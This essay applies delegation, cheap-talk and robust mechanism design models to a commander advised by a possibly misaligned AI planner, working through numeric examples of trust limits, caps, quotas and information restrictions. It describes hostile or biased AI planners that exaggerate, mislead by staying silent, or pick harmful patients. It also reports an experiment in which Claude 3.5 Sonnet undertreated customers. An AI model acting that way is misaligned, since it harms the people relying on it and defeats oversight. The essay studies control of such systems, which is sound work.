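*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) surveys research that models some uncertainty without probabilities. One motive is that designs tuned to exact probabilities can be useless in practice. In one of Carroll's examples, two bidders value an object identically half the time and independently the rest. A seller who knows this can extract the object's full value by making each bidder accept a side bet on whether their bids will match. Nobody runs auctions this way, because the seller would have to know the odds and be confident that the bidders know them too. Carroll presents the newer models as a complement to Bayesian ones.

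Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, add that a worst-case criterion lets a designer avoid specifying parameters she cannot quantify. The distribution of an AI planner's possible goals is plausibly one such parameter.

The commander loses fairly little by this kind of caution. If she thinks a misaligned planner always wants the whole reserve committed, as in the earlier example with a bias of 1, her best rule is to follow reports up to 0.76, with no lower limit.

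| Commander's rule, with α = 0.9 | Her loss if misaligned planners always want the whole reserve | Her loss if they are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Follow reports up to 0.76 | 0.0192 | 0.0485 |
| Follow reports from 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.0233 | 0.0364 |

Adding the lower limit costs her 0.004 if her theory of misalignment is right and saves her 0.012 if the planner is hostile instead.

Brooks and Du also make the case against their own approach. If one design yields 1 in every situation and another yields 2 in all but one, where it yields 0, a worst-case criterion selects the first, even if the one bad situation is far-fetched. They suggest checking whether the worst case that determines the result is plausible and, if it isn't, excluding it and solving the problem again.

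If the commander skips this step, she can end up ignoring a lot of good advice. Suppose α is 0.4 and misaligned planners are biased upward by only 0.04. If she took every report literally, her expected loss would be less than 0.001. Under her worst-case rule, she ignores the planner because α is below one half, and her expected loss is 0.0833.

A less severe criterion is to minimize regret, the gap between what a rule delivers and the best result possible in the circumstances. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) applies both criteria to a sender who has no probabilities for the receiver's type. The two criteria can also lead to different choices in the five-option example. Suppose the commander can only obey or guess, L is 10, and misaligned planners are either random or hostile, with unknown odds. Obeying gives her 0.72 or −0.10, and guessing gives her 0.25. The max-min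 rule is to guess. But guessing could give her 0.47 less than obeying would have, while obeying could give her at most 0.35 less than guessing would have, so the regret rule is to obey. Obeying remains the minimum-regret choice until L reaches 11. Striking off the fifth option is still better than either obeying or guessing.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Dworczak and Smolin replace a full list of possible goals with the single number α, but the commander still has to estimate it, for example from tests or a track record. She could instead treat α as a measure of her own caution and choose it without evidence about the planner. Fudenberg and Liang use their weights this way, and the formula resembles a criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which weights the best and worst outcomes according to the decision maker's attitude. But if she chooses α this way,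 V is no longer a lower limit on her average payoff, because α need not match how often planners are aligned.

If α is meant as a probability, a moderate error in estimating it does limited damage in the reserve decision. A commander who uses the limits for α = 0.9 still does better than with no advice as long as the true figure is above 0.73. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that many worst-case designs are much more sensitive to such errors, and their guarantees can fail when the true probabilities are only slightly outside the set the designer allowed for. They propose enlarging the set to include all nearby probabilities before looking for the best rule.

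The guarantee also assumes that an aligned planner accurately reports what the evidence supports. A well-meaning planner that misreads its sensors violates this assumption. For the guarantee to cover such mistakes, α must be the probability that the planner is both honest and competent, which may be much lower than the probability that its goals are right.

Finally, V averages over aligned and hostile planners, but a commander usually has only one planner. If she consults it in a hundred battles, there is a 90% chance that it is aligned in all of them and a 10% chance that it is hostile and could harm her in every one. If it is hostile, her expected loss is 0.283 per battle even with the trust region, more than three times what she would lose with no planner.

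## When is handing over the decision safer than asking for advice?

So far the commander has always made the final decision. She could instead let the planner commit the reserve without her approval. When she only asks for advice, being able to ignore it protects her. She would lose that protection by handing over the decision, but a planner that makes the decision has no reason to disguise what it knows.

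Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a decision maker should delegate rather than ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. At a bias b of 0.04, the commander's loss is b², or 0.0016, if she lets the planner decide, and 0.0132 if she asks for its advice. Halving a small bias roughly halves the loss from asking but cuts the loss from delegating to a quarter.

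Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, gives the formulas for larger biases. A planner with full control of the decision can commit more than the whole reserve, say by borrowing troops from elsewhere. Without a planner, the commander's loss is 0.0833.

| Bias b | Loss from asking for advice | Loss from a free hand | Loss from a free hand up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
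| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Ottaviani proves that in this game, delegating the decision is better than asking for advice whenever the advice would be informative, which is when the bias is below 1/4. Delegating is also better than deciding alone until the bias reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.29. With a bias of 0.27, for example, the commander would learn nothing from the planner's advice, but she should still let it decide.

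The last column adds a cap on the commitment, a rule Holmström found in the 1970s. The cap binds when the right share is above 1 − 2b. In those cases the right share averages 1 − b, so the capped commitment is correct on average. The cap makes little difference at a bias of 0.04, but it keeps some delegation worthwhile until the bias reaches 1/2.

### Why keeping a veto can hurt

Delegation helps only if the commander cannot take it back, because a planner that expects corrections will start exaggerating again. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose the commander can reject the planner's figure, and half the reserve goes in if she does. She would reject a proposal of 0.55, because it would reveal that the right share is 0.51. Since the planner can't get a figure slightly above one half,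 it asks for more. In equilibrium, half the reserve goes in when the right share is between 0.46 and 0.54, and the planner proposes 0.66 when it is between 0.54 and 0.62. She accepts 0.66 because the right share then averages 0.58, which is as far from 0.66 as from 0.50. In all other cases the planner gets its favourite share. Her loss is 0.0019 with the veto, compared with 0.0016 under full delegation.

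That loss is small, and a commander who fears a much larger bias might gladly accept it. But it is still a loss, so requiring a human to approve every decision of an AI system doesn't automatically improve the decisions. If the human can't evaluate the proposals and approves them all, the requirement amounts to delegation.

### When the bias itself is uncertain

If the planner's bias is random, the loss from a free hand is the average of b² over its possible values, which equals

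(mean bias)² + variance of the bias.

If a planner with a mean bias of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2 decides, the commander's average loss is 0.0416, and the mean contributes only 0.0016 of that. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation is above 0.29, the planner is worse than no planner even when it knows the right share exactly, so better information can't help. (The limit is about 0.33 if the bias is always the same size, up or down, and the planner can't choose less than zero or more than the whole reserve.) Showing that an AI system errs upward as often as downward is therefore not enough reason to let it decide, because the commander also needs to know how large the errors are.

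Uncertainty about the direction of the bias can also reverse Dessein's ranking. Ottaviani considers a bias of +b or −b with equal odds, the case in which hiding the direction made precise advice possible. In the best equilibrium, the commander always loses less by asking than by handing over the decision. With b = 0.3, she loses 0.054 by asking and 0.090 by handing over.

However, she gets 0.054 only if the two parties settle on the most informative equilibrium and both know the odds. Her loss from handing over the decision depends on neither condition, because a planner that makes the decision itself doesn't have to predict how she will interpret what it says. To compare handing over the decision with deciding alone, she needs only an estimate of the average squared bias. This is an advantage when the adviser is an AI system whose beliefs about its user are unknown, though the estimate may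 be hard to get.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested a similar choice in a laboratory experiment. A worker learned which of four situations held. In three of them the worker and the manager wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite projects, with a third project as a compromise. The manager could ask for advice or delegate the decision, and could rule out some projects when delegating. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, rule out the project the worker would want in a conflict if the chance is between 52% and 70%, and leave the worker no choice if it is below 52%.

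Managers who delegated tightened the restrictions as conflict became more likely. But the choice between asking for advice and delegating showed no clear trend. Managers often kept the decision, and this worked better than the simplest equilibria predict because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted.

### One cap or a menu?

Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, asks whether the decision maker should offer the planner a choice of limits, so that its choice reveals its bias. In the model, the bias is never negative, and the decision maker knows how likely each possible bias is. If the decision maker dislikes large errors strongly enough, the best rule is to set the same cap whatever the planner's bias. This holds for any number of possible biases and any odds.

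With squared losses, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided that this cap is above the largest possible bias. If the planner is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4, the best cap is 0.72. The commander's expected loss is then 0.044, compared with 0.059 if the size of the reserve is the only limit.

If the decision maker minds large errors less, a menu of permissions does better than a single cap. Suppose the commander offers two permissions: "anything from 0.40 to 0.85", or "anything up to 0.30, or exactly 0.90". The unbiased planner picks the second because its preferred share is often low. The biased planner's preferred share is never below 0.40 and often falls in the gap between 0.30 and 0.90, so it picks the first. But that gap forces the unbiased planner into larger errors. With squared losses, this menu gives the commander a loss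 of 0.056, so she should keep the single cap.

### Rules for many decisions at once

A commander with several decisions to make can use rules that depend much less on the planner's bias. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) assumes the commander knows only a set of goals the planner might have, and looks for the rule with the best worst-case result over that set. He calls a rule aligned delegation if it leads a planner with any goal in the set to do exactly what a planner with the commander's goal would do.

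Suppose there are ten sectors, each with its own reserve, and the right shares are independent and uniform. The commander fixes ten commitments in advance (1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11), and the planner only ranks the sectors to decide which commitment each one gets. The commander's expected loss is 0.015 per sector, against 0.083 without a planner. With N sectors, the expected loss per sector is 1/(6(N + 1)). The loss is the same whether the planner's bias is 0.04 or 0.4.

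The ranking rule requires both parties' goals to have what economists call increasing differences, meaning that the gain from a larger commitment over a smaller one is at least as great where the need is greater. If a planner with such a goal gave a large commitment to a quiet sector and a small one to a threatened sector, it could swap them and be no worse off, so it has no reason to misreport the ranking.

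Frankel proves that if the set of possible goals is rich enough, the commander can't improve her worst case by giving the planner more freedom, such as a choice between two lists of ten commitments. With such a set, the planner might care overwhelmingly about the total committed and pick the list with the larger total whatever the battlefield looked like. Its choice would then carry no information, so she would do at least as well by choosing the list herself.

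If the decisions come one at a time, the planner cannot rank them all in advance. It can instead work through a quota, a fixed list of commitments that it must use up. But increasing differences are no longer enough to ensure that the planner uses the quota as the commander would. In a battlefield version of Frankel's example, one unit must go out on one of two days, and each day's need is equally likely to be low, medium or high. If the first day's need is medium, a commander who regards that as almost no need would save the unit for the second day, while a planner that regards it as almost a high need would send the unit now. Both agree that greater needs should come first, but they disagree about how a medium need compares with an unknown one. Quotas work if both parties have squared losses, because both then rank uncertain needs by their averages.

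If the planner's bias is the same in every sector, a budget, where the commander fixes only the total, does better than a ranking. Suppose two sectors need 0.2 and 0.6, and the budget is 1.0. A planner with a bias of 0.4 wants to commit 0.6 and 1.0, but must cut each by 0.3 to stay within the budget, which leaves 0.3 and 0.7. An unbiased planner would raise each by 0.1 and reach the same figures. With ten sectors, the expected loss falls to about 0.008 per sector.

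| Rule | What the planner decides | What its goal must share with the commander's | A planner that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The order of the sectors | Larger commitments matter at least as much where the need is greater | One that prefers the reverse order |
| Quota | When to use each commitment on a list | Squared losses, so that both rank uncertain needs by their averages | One that values medium needs differently |
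| Budget | How to divide a fixed total | Squared losses and the same bias in every sector | One that prefers even or extreme divisions |

A planner can prefer the reverse order without being hostile. If heavy fighting destroys vehicles, the vehicle-moving planner gains most from large commitments in the sectors where nothing is happening. If it reverses the ranking of ten sectors, the commander loses 0.288 per sector, more than three times her loss without a planner. She should not use these ten commitments if the chance of a reversed ranking is above one quarter. If she moved the commitments closer to one half, she could still benefit from the ranking as long as that chance was below one half.

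A planner that is indifferent to the fighting barely satisfies Frankel's condition. Every ranking serves its goal equally well, and Frankel assumes that the planner breaks such ties in the decision maker's favor. As with the alien planners who gave useful comparisons, the slightest preference for the wrong order would spoil the result.

### When uncertainty justifies more discretion

A commander who knows less about the planner's goal doesn't always need to allow it less freedom. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) shows that this depends on what she doesn't know. In the paper's model, the decision maker knows which action the agent would choose if it were free, but not how it would choose among second-best options if that action were forbidden. She judges each set of permitted actions by its worst case.

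They find that the permitted set should be convex, meaning it has no gaps. Suppose the commander permits shares of up to 0.3 or at least 0.7, and the planner prefers 0.45. She can't tell whether it will choose 0.3 or 0.7. Permitting the shares in between removes this doubt. Tanner's menus have gaps, but they work because the commander knows how each type of planner would weigh the alternatives.

A limit can do more harm than the bias it was meant to contain when there is more than one quantity to decide. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in an earlier presentation of the work, give an example that fits the choice of a new position for the reserve on a circular map of radius 1. The planner's preferred position is equally likely to be any point on the map. The commander prefers a position in the same direction from the centre, but only 60% as far out.

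If she knew that the planner would always take the permitted point nearest to its favourite, she would confine the reserve to a circle of radius 0.43. If she doesn't know this, a planner that wants a point on the edge of the map might stop anywhere on the near side of her circle, up to 65 degrees off the right direction. The reserve could then end up 0.57 from where she wants it, compared with 0.40 if she set no limit. Her best rule for the worst case, over all the points the planner might want, is to set no limit, even though this permits positions she would never choose herself. If she wanted the reserve to move less than half as far as the planner does, the best rule would be to leave it at the centre.

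Alonso and colleagues also show that if the two parties agree on enough of the dimensions, the agent should have full discretion on all of them. If a planner is not allowed to send as many troops as it wants, it might compensate by changing their route or timing, which it would otherwise have chosen well.

The case for more discretion depends on the decision maker knowing what the planner would do if left alone. Without restrictions, it takes its favourite action, so its other preferences don't matter. In an extension where she knows only a range for that action, a convex set of permitted actions is still best, but she may want a much smaller one. If the planner is an AI with an alien objective, she may not know its favourite action. Observing the system when it faces no restrictions would help her, but only if it behaves the same way later.

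### Fixing how many and limiting what the AI knows

Frankel's quotas don't protect against a planner that wants the wrong cases chosen. Fudenberg and Liang allow for such a planner and add a second safeguard by restricting its information. In their example of an AI that picks patients for treatment, the institution sets a separate treatment rate for each group of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if the patient is harmed, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

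Suppose treatment helps 40% of a group and harms the other 60%. Without the AI, the institution would treat nobody, for a payoff of 0. Now suppose the AI can tell exactly who would benefit and must treat 40% of the group. An aligned AI treats only those who would benefit, for a payoff of +0.4, while a hostile one treats only people who would be harmed, for −0.4. If the hostile AI could choose how many people to treat, it could treat everyone who would be harmed, for −0.6.

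A lower rate reduces both the potential gain and the potential loss, to +0.2 and −0.2 at a rate of 20%. Fudenberg and Liang call the best available combinations of best-case and worst-case outcomes the risk-reward frontier. With unrestricted information, the frontier is a straight line, which reflects the one-for-one trade-off described earlier.

Restricting the AI's inputs improves the ratio of potential gain to potential loss. Suppose the institution withholds or coarsens data so that a patient's chance of benefiting, given what the AI sees, can be as high as 100% but never below 29%. An aligned AI can then identify 15% of the group as certain to benefit, for +0.15. A hostile AI that must also treat 15% can at worst pick patients with a 29% chance, for about −0.06. The potential gain is now 2.4 times the potential loss. These limits are the best for an institution that gives the worst case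 a weight of 0.6 and the best case 0.4. With unrestricted inputs, the same institution would not use the AI.

The institution limits only the evidence of harm because it would otherwise treat nobody in this group. Evidence that a patient will certainly benefit helps an aligned AI choose whom to treat, while a hostile AI can use it only to pass over someone who would have gone untreated anyway. But a hostile AI that knows which patients treatment will certainly harm can fill its quota with them. In a group where treatment usually helps, the institution would otherwise treat everyone and needs the AI only to pick exceptions, so it should give the AI full evidence of harm and limit the evidence of benefit.

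Fudenberg and Liang also work out which groups to hand over first. In their example, treatment helps 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 of those over 75. The institution should rely on the AI if the weight it puts on the worst case is below 0.90 for the youngest group, 0.71 for the middle group and 0.56 for the oldest. It should start with the group whose success rate is closest to one half, because it knows least about what to do there and a bad choice does little harm. Limits on the AI's inputs can keep every young patient's chance of benefiting close to 4/9, so the average loss from a badly chosen patient is little more than 0.11. In the oldest group, no limit on inputs can guarantee a chance above 10%, so the loss is at least 0.8.

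A figure such as 29% is hard to guarantee in practice. The institution would have to know how much anyone could infer from the data, including an AI that finds patterns the institution's staff can't see. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as free choices and leave open how to derive them from real variables. They also consider only an AI that is fully aligned or fully hostile, so their limits may be too strict for one that is merely biased.

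### One decision or every decision?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between handing an AI system one type of decision and being willing to hand it any decision, which the paper calls universal delegation. If the commander and the planner have the same values, a theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that universal delegation requires total trust, which means that whenever the commander learns that the planner expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t.

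Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the planner's values may differ from hers, universal delegation requires close to perfect alignment. Whenever she would strictly prefer one act to another after learning what the planner believes and wants, the planner must prefer it too, because she might face a choice between any two acts. Suppose the right share is 0.41 and the only options are 0.40 and 0.44. A planner with a bias of 0.04 wants 0.45 and picks 0.44, although 0.40 is closer to the right share. It therefore fails the test for universal delegation, even though her loss from giving it the ordinary reserve decision is only 0.0016.

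For a particular type of decision, the commander can weigh the planner's accuracy against its misalignment. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, and she gains 2.00 on average by always opening it. Bob can first rule out one value that isn't in the box. If he shared her preferences, letting him decide would give her 2.33 on average. But he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal odds, and this reduces her average to 1.92. His extra knowledge raises her average by 0.33 and his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If his misalignment were slightly smaller, she could do better by letting him decide.

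Delegation can also change which options are available, which Herrmann and colleagues call an agent's reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but he can open two good boxes that she can't. Her boxes yield 0.67 on average and his yield 1.90, so she would gain by delegating even if he kept 1 per box for himself.

Giving the planner more powers can also make delegation more dangerous. A planner that can redirect supplies or negotiate with allies will face decisions the commander never had to make, some of them with far worse options. An estimate of its bias based on past reserve decisions doesn't cover these new decisions, so she has to reconsider whether to delegate each time the planner gains a new power.

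## Is a far more competent adviser better or worse for the receiver?

In the Crawford–Sobel model, an adviser who knows the state usually helps the receiver, which seems to favour expertise. But the adviser's advantage in that model is very small, because the planner knows only one number that the commander doesn't, the right share. If the planner recommended a precise share, the commander could subtract the bias and learn everything the planner knows, so the planner's advice has to be vague.

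A far more competent planner knows thousands of things that the commander doesn't. It might propose a plan full of routes, timings and radio frequencies. Even if the commander knew exactly how the planner's goal differed from hers, she couldn't work out from this plan which other plan would suit her better. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) shows that this difficulty can reverse the standard result, so that the adviser gives precise advice and the receiver follows it.

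### Advice that the commander cannot reverse-engineer

In a version of their model, the commander chooses among plans ordered by how far they depart from her standing plan. Each plan overcommits the reserve by some amount, which is negative if it commits too little. She wants this amount to be 0, and the planner wants b = 0.04. Both know the standing plan overcommits by 0.30. Each step away from it lowers the overcommitment by 0.10 on average, but the amount wanders unpredictably around this trend. The planner knows how much every plan overcommits, while the commander knows only the trend and how much the amounts wander around it.

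The result of the plan a steps away, written ψ(a), follows a random path called a Brownian motion:

ψ(a) = 0.30 − 0.10a + σW(a).

The term W(a) is noise with mean zero and variance a, so plans further from the standing plan are less predictable. The number σ, here 0.1, sets the size of the noise.

Without a planner, the commander's expected loss from going a steps out is (0.30 − 0.10a)² + 0.01a. This is smallest at 2.5 steps, where she overcommits by 0.05 on average and her expected loss is 0.0275. Beyond that point, the extra risk raises her expected loss by more than the better average lowers it.

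Now the planner recommends the nearest plan that overcommits by exactly 0.04. Following it costs her 0.0016. She knows that some plan further out would suit her perfectly, but not which one. If she goes x steps beyond the recommendation, her expected loss is

(0.04 − 0.10x)² + 0.01x = 0.0016 + 0.002x + 0.01x²,

which is above 0.0016 for every positive x. Plans nearer than the recommended one are certainly worse, because the planner would have recommended the first to come down to 0.04. She therefore accepts the recommendation, although she knows that it serves the planner's goal rather than hers.

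Aybas and Callander call what a recommendation reveals about the other options its informational spillover. In the standard game the spillover is complete. Here the commander learns little more than that plans just either side of the recommended one probably have similar results, and that all the nearer plans are worse. The spillover also depends on which of its favourite plans the planner recommends. If it recommended the furthest plan that overcommits by 0.04, she would know that every plan beyond it overcommits by less, and she would be tempted to go further.

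The planner gets its favourite result, as it would with full authority. The commander still has the right to decide but no reason to overrule the planner, so the difference Dessein found between asking for advice and delegating disappears. The amount of bias she tolerates depends on how unpredictable the plans are.

| Size of the noise, σ | Her loss without a planner | Biases at which she follows precise advice | Her loss if b = 0.04 |
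|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0073 | up to 0.0125 | she overrides the advice |
| 0.10 | 0.0275 | up to 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| 0.20 | 0.0800 | up to 0.20 | 0.0016 |
| 0.25 | 0.0900 | anything below 0.30 | 0.0016 |

The limit in the third column is σ² divided by twice the average improvement per step, capped at 0.30, the amount by which the standing plan overcommits. In the last row, the commander would never leave the standing plan on her own, so following the planner's advice changes her loss from 0.30² to b². A commander who understands less therefore gains more from the planner and accepts a larger bias. But if the planner's favourite result is 0.30 or more, it prefers the standing plan or something worse, so she has no reason to follow it.

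Precise advice also fails if the bias is too large relative to the noise. With σ = 0.1 and a bias of 0.10, she would go half a step beyond the recommendation and cut her expected loss from 0.0100 to 0.0075. A planner that foresaw this would recommend a nearer plan, she would correct for that, and the two would again keep adjusting to each other.

### Does this depend on the random path?

Shortening the list of plans can restore precise advice. If only plans up to a certain distance are available, there may be none that brings overcommitment down to the planner's favourite level. The planner then recommends the plan with the lowest overcommitment, which is also the best one for the commander. She can't tell when this has happened, and overriding the planner in such a case would certainly hurt her. Aybas and Callander prove that for any bias below the status quo gap, she follows every recommendation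 if the list is short enough. Her expected loss is then somewhat above b², because the planner can't always reach its favourite level.

This works only if the planner knows the whole list. If the receiver could also choose plans beyond the limit of its knowledge, a recommendation at that limit would give her no evidence against those plans, and with a large bias she would choose one of them. In this respect, a planner that knows more is better for both.

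A simpler example from the same paper has no random path. The recommended plan misses the commander's ideal by b. Her ideal plan is equally likely to be the next one or the one after it. Every other plan, including the wrong one of those two, misses by 100b. Because her loss is the square of the miss, a wrong guess would be 10,000 times as bad for her as following the recommendation, so she would have to be more than 99.99% sure which plan was right before overriding the planner.

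Other equilibria exist, including babbling, but there is a fairly good argument for expecting this one. It passes some tests of whether the adviser could break out of an equilibrium by saying something in ordinary language that the receiver ought to believe. All equilibria that pass one of these tests, announcement-proofness, have the same outcome. But no equilibrium of the standard game passes the related test proposed by Joseph Farrell.

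### What if the commander cannot bound the bias?

Aybas and Callander assume that the receiver knows b. The commander follows the recommendation because she knows that her loss will be only 0.0016. If she doesn't know b, her ignorance of the plans' outcomes, which made her willing to follow advice, also leaves her unable to tell a good plan from a terrible one. A planner biased toward undercommitting by 0.50 can find a plan that does so, since the random path eventually reaches any level below its starting point. Her loss from following that plan is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the standing plan.

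Greater competence removes the planner's errors but doesn't change the planner's target. If the planner misses its target by a random error, the commander's expected loss from obeying is b², the square of the planner's bias, plus the variance of that error. Removing an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts her loss from 0.0116 to 0.0016 when the bias is 0.04, but only from 0.17 to 0.16 when the bias is 0.4.

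Greater competence can make the commander worse off if it lets the planner search more options. Suppose the planner picks whichever of n plans scores highest on its own goal, and each plan's value to the commander has correlation ρ with that score. If scores and values are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the chosen plan's expected value to the commander is ρ times the expected top score, where 0 is the value of an average plan. The expected top score rises with n, so when ρ is negative, a wider search leaves the commander with a worse plan on average.

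| Plans searched | Planner's expected top score | Value to her if ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0 | If ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0 | −0.97 |

If she knew that ρ was negative, she would ignore the planner. If she thought 0.5 and −0.2 were equally likely, obeying would be worth 0.15 times the top score on average, and she should prefer the planner that searches a million plans. But without probabilities for the planner's goals, she can conclude only that a wider search increases both the possible gain and the possible loss from obeying.

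### Services whose quality the buyer never learns

Mechanics and doctors raise a milder version of the same problem. A customer whose car works after an expensive repair can't tell whether a cheap one would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the category to an existing classification of goods in 1973 (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives examples of the other categories: buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes before paying, and find out about a wine by drinking it.

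A military plan can be a credence good too. If the commander wins with a large operation, she may never learn whether a small one would have been enough. She can recognize bad advice from the outcome only when the adviser recommended a small operation and she needed a large one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this undertreatment. The expert can also overtreat, by providing the expensive service when the cheap one would do, or overcharge, by providing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one.

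In this game, prices can make a profit-seeking expert honest. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses the following numbers. A working car is worth 10 to the customer. The fault is equally likely to be minor or major. A minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only minor faults, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes both. The customer can see which repair the mechanic carried out.

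| Price of minor and major repair | Mechanic's profit on each | What the mechanic does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | Always the minor repair | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Always the major repair | 2 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Whichever the car needs | 5 |

With equal mark-ups, the mechanic has nothing to gain from a false diagnosis. Customers can work this out from the prices, so a mechanic who charges unequal mark-ups loses business. Verifiability, the customer's ability to see which repair took place, prevents overcharging because the mechanic can't bill for a major repair without doing one.

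Under liability, where the law requires the mechanic to fix the car, a single price of 5 for any fault is enough. The mechanic then chooses the cheapest repair that works, and the customer again gains 5 on average. With neither liability nor verifiability, the mechanic always does the minor repair and charges the higher price. Customers expect this and stay away unless that price is low.

### Why these remedies need a known goal

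Equal mark-ups work only if the customer knows what each repair costs the mechanic, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is "obviously a very strong assumption". The customer also has to know that the mechanic wants money. A commander who wanted to use the same method with an AI planner would have to know what it gains from each recommendation.

The planner that wants as many vehicles moving as possible always recommends a large operation, which moves 600 vehicles, over a small one, which moves 200. The receiver could make it indifferent by promising to send another 400 vehicles on exercise whenever it recommends a small operation. But if its goal is really total distance driven, and vehicles on exercise cover less distance, it still recommends the large operation every time.

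Equal mark-ups remove the expert's reason to lie, but they don't give the expert a reason to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert gives the right treatment and that everybody knows this. The alien planner's comparisons had the same weakness, because they were credible only if the planner was exactly indifferent.

Liability requires less knowledge of the planner's goal, but the commander must be able to recognise a failure and impose a penalty that sets back that goal. A fine deters a mechanic because mechanics value money, but it may not deter an AI planner. If a plan's harm appears years later, the planner may escape any penalty. Verifiability requires the commander to understand what the planner has done. A customer can ask a mechanic to leave the replaced part in the boot of the car, but this helps only if the customer can recognise the part. Similarly,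 the commander can count the vehicles in an operation but may be unable to read the software that directs them.

Erlei ran experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) played the expert. In one condition, the human customers could verify the treatment and the model had data from earlier human markets. The model set theoretically sound prices, which attracted more customers, but still undertreated many of them.

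Knowing the objective did help in another experiment, where human experts could choose an objective for the model and let it decide for them. When customers could see the objective, experts who had told the model to maximise the total payoff won business from the others, and these markets worked better than purely human ones. When customers couldn't see it, the gain disappeared. The objective was a single sentence of instructions, which is easy to disclose, but no such sentence records the goals that a system acquires in training.

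### Possibilities that the commander has not thought of

So far, the commander has been uncertain which random path the plans follow, but she can describe every possible path and say how likely each is. She would be unaware of a possibility if it were missing from her description altogether. For example, a plan might rely on a jamming signal that also blinds an ally's air defences, when nobody on her staff knows that jamming can do this.

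The receiver can't apply Bayes' rule to the missing possibility. To update a hypothesis, she multiplies its probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. A hypothesis that isn't on her list has no probability to multiply. This is different from a probability of zero, which would mean that she had considered the hypothesis and ruled it out.

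If she thinks a plan has a 70% chance of success and then learns that the ally could be blinded, she could keep the 7 to 3 odds of success for cases where the ally is unaffected. But her earlier beliefs don't determine how much probability she should give the new possibility.

She may well suspect that her list is incomplete. She could set aside 5% for "something I haven't thought of", but she couldn't update that figure, because she has no way to work out how likely the planner's recommendation would be if it were true. A worst-case rule doesn't solve the problem either, because she can find the worst case only among the outcomes she has listed.

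Two earlier results depend on the receiver having a complete list of possibilities. The first, that listening never hurts on average, holds only for averages over the possibilities she has considered. The second is that she can treat a planner's silence as a sign that it is hiding something, but she can't be suspicious of silence about jamming if she doesn't know there is anything to say about it. A planner that never lies could therefore mislead her by not raising the subject, and the more its knowledge exceeds hers, the more such subjects there are likely to be.

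### When a less informed adviser is better

In some models, the receiver prefers a less informed adviser even though she knows exactly how its goal differs from hers. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies an adviser who has several true pieces of evidence but can show only one, such as a politician choosing which statistic to quote.

Suppose the planner knows the right share and holds n scouts' reports, each equal to the right share plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. It can't forge a report. The commander has no useful prior, and the limits at 0 and 1 don't matter. A planner that shares her goal shows her the report closest to the truth. One that wants a much larger commitment shows her the highest. She knows this, so she subtracts the average amount by which the highest report exceeds the truth, and the planner doesn't shift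 her decision on average. But the highest report varies more around its average than the most accurate one does around the truth, so her decisions are less accurate than they would be with a planner that shares her goal.

| Planner's goal | Reports it holds | Her loss, normal errors | Her loss, fat-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 2 | 0.0036 | 0.0025 |
| Far from hers | 3 | 0.0056 | 0.0071 |
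| Far from hers | 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0082 |

With normal errors, the planner with 1,000 reports is the best of the three, because the highest of so many reports is quite predictable. The last column uses the Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common. The highest report then stays unpredictable no matter how many the planner has. In this case, the commander does better with a like-minded planner that has two reports than with a distant one that has a thousand. She would even prefer the distant planner to have three reports rather than a thousand.

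Haghtalab and colleagues prove that with Laplace errors, a receiver prefers an aligned adviser with at least two pieces of evidence to any better-informed adviser whose goal is far enough from hers. With normal errors, she prefers the better-informed adviser, whatever its goal, if it is sufficiently well informed. The advantage of the less-informed adviser also disappears if the adviser can commit in advance to a rule for choosing what to show.

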